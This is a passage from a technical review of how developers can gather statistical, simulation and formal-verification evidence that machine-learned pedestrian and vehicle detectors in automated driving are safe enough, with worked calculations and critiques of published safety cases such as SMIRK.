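Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach. They argue that software does not fail at random as worn machinery does, and that the assumption of a constant probability of failure is usually wrong. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, causing it to fail. The 65,535 successful runs before that would appear to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Another is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

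They would rely on better requirements and on formal methods, which check software by mathematical proof. They point out that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. In the accidents where software contributed, it had correctly implemented unsafe requirements.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example meets the model's conditions. An assessor first has to define a trial, including the program's starting state, and then show that the outcome does not depend on earlier trials. The counter's outcome does depend on them unless the operator resets it before each run. In the other example, the date affects the result, so a test without a leap day has not sampled the conditions of use. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a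 simple interlock that stores nothing between runs.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, argue that the leap-year example shows a textbook sampling mistake and is no reason to give up statistics. They agree that testing cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹, but many systems need much less reliability. The main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail in up to one demand in 1,000 because the plant had other protection, and engineers showed by statistical testing that it met this limit. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini add that the good record of DO-178B is itself statistical evidence, which Daniels and Tudor present without working out how much confidence it justifies in the next aircraft.

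The replies are right about the theory, but the leap-year example is still a serious warning for perception. An engineer can find out that a program reads the date and then test 29 February. Nobody can list everything in an image that affects a neural network's output, so a tester may not know that the sample lacks the equivalent of a leap day. Daniels and Tudor prefer proof, which helps even less here because it needs a specification. A developer can reduce the risk by drawing test cases at random from real use, since they will include unlisted conditions roughly as often as those conditions occur. Even then, 600,000 encounters have only a 45% chance of including a condition that arises once in a million.

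## Evidence from labelled test data

Developers of a pedestrian detector usually have a held-out set of labelled images, mostly video frames, and rarely have 600,000 independent encounters to test it on. They measure the share of pedestrians in the images that the finished detector misses. If the images played no part in development, this share estimates how often the detector will miss pedestrians in further images from the same source.

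Risk depends not only on this average but also on which pedestrians the detector misses, in what situations, for how long, and how often those situations arise. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians, with 100 frames of each pedestrian. The first misses each pedestrian in five scattered frames, which later processing can easily fill in. The second detects 950 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the other 50. Both have a recall of 95%, but the second is far more dangerous.

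### How much a million frames are worth

Suppose a developer tests a detector on a million frames and finds no errors. If the frames were independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 3×10⁻⁶ per frame. But the frames come from 5,000 clips, each lasting 20 seconds at 10 frames per second, so they are far from independent. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question several people from one household. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

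effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames and m is the number in each clip. The correlation ρ measures how similar the results are within a clip, from 0 if the frames are independent to 1 if they all give the same result. If ρ is 0.5, the million frames are equivalent to 1,000,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about 9,950 independent ones.

| Correlation within a clip | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the error rate after no errors |
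|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 334,000 | 9×10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 47,800 | 6×10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 9,950 | 3×10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 5,000 | 6×10⁻⁴ |

A correlation of just 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by 95%. Recording the same clips at 30 frames per second would hardly increase it. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the developer would have three million frames but an effective sample size of 9,983.

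Developers can estimate the correlation from the errors they observe, but not from a test without errors, so the cautious choice is to count clips. Errors can persist across many frames. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) describe a system combining lidar and cameras that missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds (about 160 frames). Another system tracked a nonexistent object for 19 seconds. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so typical errors may be much shorter.

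### Scoring errors by their consequences

Kaul and colleagues score each missed object by the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. For a stationary object, the deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car has to brake at 2.7 m/s² for an object 40 metres away and at 6.2 m/s², an emergency stop, for one 20 metres away. For false alarms, they add up the speed the car would have lost by braking for nothing.

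In tests of three detection systems on two public data sets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds set for a critical error, so a plain error count mostly reflects errors that hardly matter. Scoring errors by severity can also change how systems rank. On the nuScenes data set, CenterPoint reported 40,172 nonexistent cars and AB3DMOT reported 36,239, but AB3DMOT's false cars would have caused 50% more speed loss in total. On the other data set, CenterPoint's would have caused more.

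The number of critical misses depends heavily on the check used to decide whether a collision was possible. The main check used by Kaul and colleagues allows for any plausible acceleration or swerve but does not account for lanes. It flagged 2,946 critical misses on nuScenes, while a stricter check that follows a single predicted path flagged 47. About 90% of the missed cars that the main check classed as critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding failures worth investigating but say they are unsuitable for safety certification.

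Other scores also account for injuries. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) weights each missed object by its criticality multiplied by the severity of a collision. For vehicles, criticality falls from nearly 1 when a collision is one second away to nearly 0 when it is four seconds away. For pedestrians, severity depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. If the formula takes speed in km/h, the severity at 50 km/h is 0.60 for a 30-year-old and 0.73 for a 75-year-old. The worst miss in a scene is then multiplied by 16 and the next worst by 4. These multipliers are judgements, and the final score between 0 and 1 cannot be converted into crashes per hour.

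Developers who want such scores also need labels that mark which objects matter. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a data set with labels of this kind, which account for how objects move.

### From missed frames to crashes

A safety case needs a probability of harm. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, set out an argument that connects this probability to test results. Its basic unit is a hazardous misperception pattern, which combines a driving situation with a run of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern,

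P(crash) = P(situation) × P(run of errors, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

Developers add up the results for all patterns and include an allowance for hazards that nobody listed. They must also show that no other perception error could cause a crash in the situation. For the allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles. Using this list assumes that software crashes in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful for perception errors that no human would make.

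In Salay and colleagues' worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and has to brake. A lidar-based detector processes 10 frames per second, and a tracker remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The researchers calculate from physics and simulation that the car crashes only if it then stops braking for at least five more frames. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

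The test frames came from KITTI, a public data set recorded in and around a German city. Each frame showed a car ahead, and crowded scenes were separated from the rest.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible share of driving | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, from a 99% confidence interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
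| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15×10⁻⁵ | 2.06×10⁻³ |

Weighting the bottom row by the shares of driving gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume that there is a stopped car every 500 metres and that 14 misses always cause a crash. A car driving at 40 km/h travels 1.11 metres per frame, so an approach ends in about 0.0022 of all frames. The result is 2.2×10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or one in about 126 hours of driving. That rate is far too high for a real car, but it is an upper limit for one hazard, and the calculation shows where the limit comes from.

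Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the final figure, although the detector did slightly better in them than in ordinary scenes. They contribute so much because the sample has only 67 crowded frames. This makes the upper limit on the miss rate much higher, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate. If more testing lowered that limit to the one for ordinary scenes, the final figure would fall more than eightfold. A developer can therefore use the argument to decide which images to collect next.

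The detector missed only three cars in crowded scenes, which is too few for the approximation behind the 11.0% limit. An exact calculation puts the limit at about 15.4% and raises the final figure sixteenfold, to 3.5×10⁻⁶ per frame.

Salay and colleagues make a more important assumption, that each miss is independent of the others. They acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If it always missed one stopped car in 100, those cars alone would add 2.2×10⁻⁵ per frame, a hundred times the published total. A test on separate frames cannot distinguish these repeated misses from scattered ones, because both can produce a miss rate of 5.2%.

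### One crash every two kilometres

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, apply the argument to a camera-based detector, using about 8,800 street images in varied weather and light. Their software sorted the images into ten clusters of similar conditions, and they excluded two clusters in which the detector was unreliable. For the other eight, the calculation is

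0.23 × 2.2×10⁻³ × 1.0 = 5.1×10⁻⁴ crashes per frame

The 0.23 is the upper estimate of how often the detector misses a stopped car ahead. The 2.2×10⁻³ is the frequency of approaches per frame, taken from the earlier example, and the 1.0 is the assumption that a miss always causes a crash. At 10 frames per second, their product is about 18 crashes per hour, or one every 2.2 kilometres. Salvi and colleagues leave it to a safety expert to decide whether this rate is acceptable, but taken literally it obviously is not.

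Much of this results from applying the 1.0 to a single missed frame. The system Salvi and colleagues describe has the same kind of tracker as before and would crash only after nine consecutive misses and five more. If misses were independent, the chance of nine in a row anywhere in 55 frames would be only 6.6×10⁻⁵.

| How misses cause a crash | Chance per approach | Crashes per frame |
|---|---|---|
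| One missed frame is enough (as published) | 0.23 | 5.1×10⁻⁴ |
| It takes nine in a row, and misses are independent | at most 6.6×10⁻⁵ | at most 1.4×10⁻⁷ |
| It takes nine in a row, but a missed car stays missed | 0.23 | 5.1×10⁻⁴ |

The worst-case assumption therefore either inflates the result by a factor of at least 3,500 or does not inflate it at all, depending on how long misses last. The test used single images, so it cannot show which is true. The simpler rule of 14 misses in any order would not help, because with a miss rate of 23%, independent frames would produce that many misses in 38% of approaches.

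Other inputs are doubtful too. The frequency of approaches is based on a speed of 40 km/h, but the operating conditions that Salvi and colleagues specify include highways. Their separate test of run-time monitors implies a hazardous miss in only about one image in 200 (0.005). Images with no car ahead and allowances for small clusters may explain some of the difference from 0.23, but the paper does not reconcile the figures. The calculation shows how to link a test result to a crash rate, but it provides little evidence about the crash rate of any actual car.

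### Weighting results by conditions of use

Both studies estimate the miss rate separately for each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs. Developers can do the same for any test whose labels record the conditions. The following figures are invented.

| Condition | Share of test images | Share of real driving | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 80% | 55% | 1% |
| Day, rain | 12% | 15% | 3% |
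| Night, dry | 7% | 22% | 5% |
| Night, rain | 1% | 8% | 20% |

The detector's average miss rate is 1.7% on the test images, but 3.7% when weighted by the operational profile. Rainy nights make up 8% of the driving and 43% of the expected misses, but only 1% of the test images.

The weights have to come from outside the test set, because its proportions may not match real use. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather records for rain and low sun, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of cars. In their example, however, they took the share of crowded scenes from KITTI itself, and Salvi and colleagues also used the proportions in their own data.

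If the test set has no images of a condition, the developer cannot rule out a miss rate of 100% in that condition. If 1% of driving takes place in fog and the test set contains no fog, the developer cannot claim an overall miss rate below 1%, however good the other results are. The developer can collect images of fog or exclude fog from the operational design domain. Salvi and colleagues excluded the detector's two worst clusters, which left 87% of their validation images inside the domain.

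Weighting also assumes that the images within each condition are typical of it. If all the rainy-night images in the test set come from well-lit streets, the 20% may be far too low for country roads, and checking that the 8% weight is correct will not reveal this.

### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system mentioned earlier, is a rare case in which outsiders can inspect both the argument and the data. A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a guard checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if both checks pass. The guard's main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training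 images.

The operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers scripted 616 walking and running scenarios for each of eight simulated figures, and used different figures for training, internal tests and final verification. Engineers who had not developed the network verified it on 208,884 images. The requirements largely follow those of Gauerhof and colleagues for pedestrian crossings.

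| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false positives. Adding the guard solved that problem but increased misses at close range almost eighteenfold. The verification team concluded that the combined system met every requirement, but it met the one for five-frame sequences only under the 3% limit in the results table. The requirement as written allows 1%, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* does not explain the difference.

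The average of 3.2% conceals another problem, which appears when the results are broken down by type of pedestrian. The verification images contain three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the guard raised the number of missed images from 74 to 87 for the woman, and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. Nearly all of the worker's misses were within 50 metres, where they amount to about 8.5% of his images. That is above the 7% limit, and SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. The paper treats children as the most difficult group and shows that they pass on their own, but it does not repeat the calculation for the worker. The likely explanation for his results is that no figure in the training data wore work clothes, so the guard rejected him as unfamiliar.

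The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The images come from 1,888 scripted scenarios, an average of about 111 images each, and 40 of those scenarios use simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids. The sample size for differences between people is only three figures. Even if those three were a random sample and SMIRK had recognised them all perfectly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for other figures would be 63%.

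SMIRK's developers claim to have shown that its learned component is safe within the specified domain in the simulator. They say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle, and that they have not analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. They also warn that their simulated world contains little that a detector could mistake for a pedestrian, and that more realistic radar signals might have changed the results of their system tests. In 25 of those tests, SMIRK braked for every pedestrian but hit two who started close to the car.

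### Errors in the labels

SMIRK's simulator provides the exact position of each pedestrian. For real images, testers depend on human annotators, who, like perception models, miss some pedestrians. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had several annotators check the pedestrian labels in KITTI and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurately placed (*From Label Error Detection to Correction*, 2025).

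A year later, the group's *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all the main object types in four data sets. Experts reviewed samples of images and found that the original labels omitted 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked as unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, the missing labels amount to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

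Missing labels hide any misses that the detector shares with the annotators. Suppose a test set has 1,000 labelled pedestrians and another 36 without labels, and the detector finds all 1,000. Its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate could be as high as 3.5%. Adding more images with the same quality of labelling would not reduce this uncertainty. The unlabelled pedestrians are also likely to be small or partly hidden, and therefore hard for the detector as well. Checking the factory vehicle's limit of one error in 200,000 encounters would require labels that are wrong even less often than that.

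Label errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. If it finds an unlabelled pedestrian, the detection counts as a false alarm, and if an annotator drew a box in the wrong place, a correct detection may count as a miss. Testers can resolve these cases by rechecking the images where the detector and the labels disagree. This doesn't reveal the pedestrians that both the detector and the annotators missed, and those matter most for safety. Automatic tools for finding label errors have the same limitation because they compare the labels with a detector's output. In the 2025 study, even the best of them missed up to 66% of the errors.

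Careful labelling takes a lot of time. For their corrected KITTI labels, the researchers collected an average of 48 answers per box, which took annotators about 125 seconds in total. Labelling one person in each of 600,000 encounters to this standard would take nearly 21,000 hours. Some disagreement would remain, because annotators cannot always tell whether a few dark pixels are a person. The researchers therefore recorded the share of annotators who saw a pedestrian instead of forcing a yes or no. They also replaced the question "Is this a pedestrian?" with questions about whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing.

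Label errors affect comparisons between detectors less than they affect individual scores. In the 2026 study, correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking mostly the same, presumably because all of them were scored against the same faulty labels. A developer can therefore be reasonably confident that one detector is better than another, even when the test set's labels are too poor to show that either is safe.

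### Conditions outside the test set

KITTI shows only clear summer days, so results from it provide no evidence about snow. Such a difference between test data and real use is a distribution shift. It can also develop after release, for example when a manufacturer changes the camera or electric scooters become popular. If a condition that was already tested becomes more common, the developer can correct the estimate by reweighting the existing results. If the change introduces something absent from the test images, the old results do not indicate whether the detector will do better or worse. SMIRK's construction worker was new to the guard in this way, and the developers could measure the effect only because they had reserved him for the verification data.

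Recorded images also cannot show how the whole car would behave. When a detector misses a pedestrian in a recording, the miss does not change the next frame, because the drive has already happened. In real use, a late detection delays braking, which changes the car's speed and what the camera records next. Salay and colleagues assume that every component except the detector works as designed, and set the chance of a crash at 1.0 because their test frames contain no information about it. To measure that chance, they suggest inserting misses into simulated drives and counting how many end in a crash.

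## Evidence that the rest of the system contains perception errors

A car whose detector loses a pedestrian for a few frames may still stop in time. Its tracker may keep estimating the pedestrian's position, its driving software may have left a safety margin, or a backup system may brake. Developers can use simulation or a mathematical analysis of the whole car to gather evidence on whether it tolerates such misses, instead of assuming, as Salay and colleagues did, that every long run of misses ends in a crash. They can also design the car so that a perception error does less damage.

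### Injecting errors into simulated drives

In a closed-loop simulator, the car's actions affect what happens next. At each time step, the simulator lists the true positions of all road users, and an error model removes, moves or adds road users in that list. The car's software uses the altered list to decide whether to brake. The simulator then moves the car and starts the next step from its new position. Developers run the same drive with and without the errors to find which errors cause collisions.

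*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports tests of a car following another on a highway. When the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the software treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. Collisions were less frequent in stop-and-go traffic, but the gap shrank to less than a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

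If the 27.3% figure also applied to Salay and colleagues' example, their crash rate would fall by a factor of less than four. The finding is more useful for repairing the software, which could keep a lost vehicle in memory for longer. Because the study concerns deliberate attacks on lidar, it does not show how often a detector loses a vehicle in normal driving.

To estimate a crash rate, developers have to inject errors that last as long as real ones and occur in the same situations. Matching the detector's average miss rate is not enough, because scattered misses and long runs of misses can produce the same average.

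### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Even a simulator spends most of its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes rare situations more frequent and then gives each one less weight, so the estimate still reflects real traffic. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one drive out of 10,000. The developers make this happen in 5,000 of 10,000 simulated drives, and the car hits the pedestrian in 100 of them.

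weight of each such drive = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

weighted number of crashes = 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02

crash rate = 0.02 / 10,000 = 2×10⁻⁶ per drive

With ordinary sampling, the developers would have needed about 50 million drives to observe 100 crashes, so the method is 5,000 times faster in this example.

The speed-up applies only to dangers that the developers chose to sample more often. The other 5,000 drives contained no crashes, but by the 3/n rule they show only that the crash rate in ordinary driving is below 6×10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the estimate. If the detector sometimes fails for no obvious reason on an empty, sunny street, oversampling pedestrians behind vans will not reveal it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual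 road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Betschinske and colleagues say the main difficulty of the method is choosing what to oversample, particularly when many factors can vary at once.

In an earlier version of the Michigan work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues applied importance sampling to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They built the simulated traffic from recordings of human driving. For vehicles cutting in ahead of the car, for example, they took the distribution of speeds and gaps from 11,701 real cases. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes their simulator, explains that a fixed list of test scenarios cannot provide a crash rate because it does not follow the frequencies of real traffic.

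Autoware had 3.01×10⁻³ crashes per simulated mile, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. At that rate, ordinary sampling would also have worked, since 33,000 simulated miles would have produced about 100 crashes. The speed-up would matter for a much better system. With ordinary sampling, testers would need a million simulated miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more often than a human driver (3×10⁻⁶ per mile).

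The test also exposed a fault that nobody had listed, in which Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. But the method is meant to judge a vehicle's decisions when its systems work without error, so a developer who wants to know how often missed pedestrians lead to crashes would have to add a realistic model of the misses.

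Liu and colleagues also drove real cars on a test track. A Tesla passed the two scenarios they tried, and an Autoware car could have been better at avoiding risky situations. They intended these runs to show that the method works on real vehicles, and a few runs cannot confirm a simulated crash rate.

### Simulated sensors and simulated traffic

Developers can avoid needing an error model by running the real detector on simulated images. The detector then produces its own errors, but they may differ from those on real roads. A simulator may draw skin, wet asphalt and low sun too cleanly, or omit the noise and dirt of a real camera. The detector may recognise simulated pedestrians more reliably than real ones, or less reliably because it was trained on photographs.

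*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) ran a detector in a closed loop on 155 simulated routes, three times each. The tests had to leave out two components for estimating distance and approach speed, because these had been trained on real images. The paper describes the result as evidence about braking behaviour rather than driving safety.

Some simulators reconstruct real scenes from recorded drives, which makes the images more realistic. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes these techniques as promising but considers it an open question whether safety guarantees can rely on them. Developers can compare the detector's errors on a real recording with its errors on the reconstruction. If it misses the same people for the same number of frames in both, they have some reason to trust the simulator for similar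 scenes. They cannot make this comparison for scenes that nobody has recorded.

Unrealistic traffic can also distort the results. *AETHER* (2026) compares 656 pairs of simulated runs by four driving systems. In one run of each pair, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other they reacted to the car. Reacting traffic reduced collisions that were not the car's fault by 28 per 100 runs. In the replayed runs, 98% of these collisions were rear-end collisions, and the car had seldom braked hard beforehand. The other vehicles had followed their recorded paths into it. Collisions that were the car's fault rose by 4 per 100 runs with reacting traffic, which could be due to chance. A developer who counted all collisions could therefore blame the car for collisions caused by the simulator.

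Betschinske and colleagues judge that simulated field testing is not yet ready to replace part of a required road test. It can already help developers find dangerous errors and compare designs. To use a simulated crash rate in a safety case, developers need evidence that the simulated errors, traffic and car responses are realistic.

### Checking the whole loop mathematically

Simulation tests a sample of possible drives, whereas probabilistic verification calculates the chance of failure over every drive a mathematical model allows. The model replaces the camera and neural network with a description of how often they make each kind of error.

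*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a simple model that describes perception with one number, the chance of failure, and calculates how the chance of an accident depends on it. To isolate the effect of perception, it assumes that the car responds perfectly to any hazard it immediately detects.

Peper and colleagues use a more detailed model and also test whether it still applies in new conditions. Their main example with a real vision network is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to gain momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and another network decides whether to push left, push right or do nothing. The analysis has three steps:

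1. The researchers divide all positions and speeds into 1,008 small tiles. They place the car in each tile, take 100 images and record the network's errors. They then calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each size of error.
2. A program called a model checker combines these intervals with the known controller and laws of motion. It chooses the worst probabilities within the intervals and calculates the lowest possible chance that the car reaches the top in time.
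3. The researchers collect new data in another environment and calculate how likely it is that the error probabilities there still lie within the old intervals.

For the original environment, they prove that

P(chance of a safe run ≥ 1 − β) ≥ 1 − α

Here 1 − β is the model checker's result, and α is the accepted chance that the data misrepresented the errors. If the model checker returns 0.69 and α is 0.05, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that at least 69% of runs will succeed. A second theorem covers the new environment by replacing α with γ, the probability that the errors there do not fit the old intervals.

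The 0.69 comes from the other example, an artificial vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting a wall. In the unchanged environment, the vehicle succeeded in every test run, so the guarantee was correct but very cautious. The guarantee also depended heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed success rate was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half as wide. A low result may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse.

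To test the third step, Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the vehicle's estimates. In ten environments with this shift, the vehicle's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the calculated confidence that the old model still applied was zero. In four tests without the shift, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. The method clearly detected large shifts. The researchers left out smaller ones, which would be harder to notice in use, because they were not certain whether the old model still covered them.

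The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires. The theorem requires the errors to fit the old intervals in every tile, but the experiments use the median confidence across tiles because a tile with little data can have very low confidence. If 20 tiles each had an independent 78% chance of fitting, the chance of all 20 fitting would be below 1%. The median can serve as a warning that conditions have changed, but it should not replace γ in a safety case.

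The proof also assumes that random influences on the image are independent from one step to the next. But fog lasts for many frames, so the model would underestimate long runs of misses. The published algorithm calculates intervals only for errors that occurred in the data. An error that never occurred in 100 images could still have a probability of up to 3%, and rare, large errors may be the most dangerous.

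The researchers acknowledge that scale is another limitation. The mountain car has only a position and a speed, and the vision network estimates only the position. The reported guarantee of 99.91% applies to starting points where the car is close to the goal and already near top speed, so it needs only a few more steps to succeed. A street with a dozen moving people would need a far larger model.

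Other papers have these problems too. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time protection of physical systems. They found that authors often describe assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely and rarely state assumptions about neural networks. A guarantee about a model applies to a real vehicle only if its assumptions hold there, so an assessor needs them stated precisely enough to test.

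### Trusting the component or guarding it

Engineers can rely less on models of perception errors if they limit what the errors can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two ways of justifying a system that uses machine learning. In the "dependability" view, which they favour, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with guards, built from conventional software where possible. In the "trustworthiness" view, engineers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. AMLAS, the York method described earlier, mostly works this way.

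The case for guards follows from the limits of testing. Engineers can justify very low failure rates for conventional software because they understand how it works, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) favour "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". The approach works best in cases like an unmanned aircraft that is safe anywhere within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave the block and turn it back, whatever the learned component is doing.

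A car has no such simple boundary. Its guard can use ordinary physics to check whether a planned path would hit anything, but only if it has the position of every object. If those positions come from the main perception network and the network has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. If the guard has its own learned perception, engineers have to justify another neural network. This problem is the best argument for the trustworthiness view, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a system such as a car needs some of both approaches.

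A guard without machine learning can be reliable but crude. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can use radar and conventional software to stop for an obstacle ahead. Engineers can justify strong confidence in it within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls these conditions a "micro-ODD". But emergency braking acts late and brakes hard, which can cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about other hazards. The American Automobile Association found that existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

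### Layers of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining guards in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a normal control system, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds while it continues to run, and a simple shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, and the limitation system makes them rare.

In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system that builds a simpler picture of the road. Suppose the main system detects a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unknown obstacle at the last moment and stop the car abruptly. The middle layer could have detected the obstacle earlier and changed lanes. Engineers would only need to show that the middle layer keeps emergency stops acceptably rare, not that it always works.

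The table simplifies the designs that Bloomfield and Rushby compare.

| Protection | If the main network misses a pedestrian | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car drives on | No assurance |
| Guard that uses the main network's list of objects | The guard does not know about the pedestrian | Cannot be assured |
| Guard that uses a list combined from two different networks | The other network may have detected the pedestrian | Weak assurance |
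| Conventional emergency backup with its own sensor | The car brakes hard if the sensor detects the pedestrian in time | Assurable in limited conditions |
| Combined list and conventional backup | The car may react early, and the backup brakes if it does not | Assurable, with fewer emergency stops |

The "assurable" rating in the last two rows holds only if the backup covers all the relevant hazards. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, and a selector that chooses between them. The selector would have to recognise the conditions correctly, perhaps using machine learning, though this should be simpler than understanding the whole scene.

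Combining several sources can also introduce errors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then repeatedly reclassified her as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle" as it switched between sensors and the sensors' own classifications changed. As a result, it never correctly predicted where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say that newer cars combine their sensors better, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the result.

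### A guard for the factory vehicle

A guard could greatly reduce the testing that the driverless factory vehicle needs. Its learned component may wrongly conclude that a person is giving way in at most 5×10⁻⁶ of encounters, which takes 600,000 encounters without an error to demonstrate. Now suppose a guard catches 99% of these errors and stops the vehicle. The rate of dangerous errors is

P(component errs) × P(guard misses the error, given that the component erred)

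If the guard misses 1%, the component can be allowed to err in up to one in 2,000 encounters (5×10⁻⁴). By the 3/n rule, testers need 6,000 encounters to demonstrate this rate. One vehicle would collect them in 300 hours instead of 30,000.

The guard's 1% miss rate must hold in the encounters where the component fails, which are unlikely to be typical. Suppose fog drifts in through the loading doors during 2% of encounters and causes half of the component's errors. The guard misses 1% of errors in clear air but 50% in fog. Overall, it misses 25.5% of the component's errors, so the component's limit is about 2×10⁻⁵ and the test takes about 153,000 encounters. The guard then shortens the test fourfold instead of a hundredfold. Testing the guard on all encounters could easily hide the problem, because the guard would fail in only about 2% of them.

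Testing the guard properly requires errors made by the component. By the 3/n rule, the guard must catch 300 of them without a miss to support a miss rate of at most 1%. A component that errs once in 2,000 encounters takes about 600,000 encounters to produce 300 errors, which is as long as the original test. If the component passes its own test of 6,000 encounters without an error, that test provides no errors for testing the guard.

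Developers can avoid this only by obtaining errors with less effort. They might stage difficult encounters, use errors from earlier versions of the component or inject errors in simulation. They then have to show that these errors are as hard for the guard to catch as the real ones. If none of the staged encounters take place in fog, the guard may pass easily and still fail in service.

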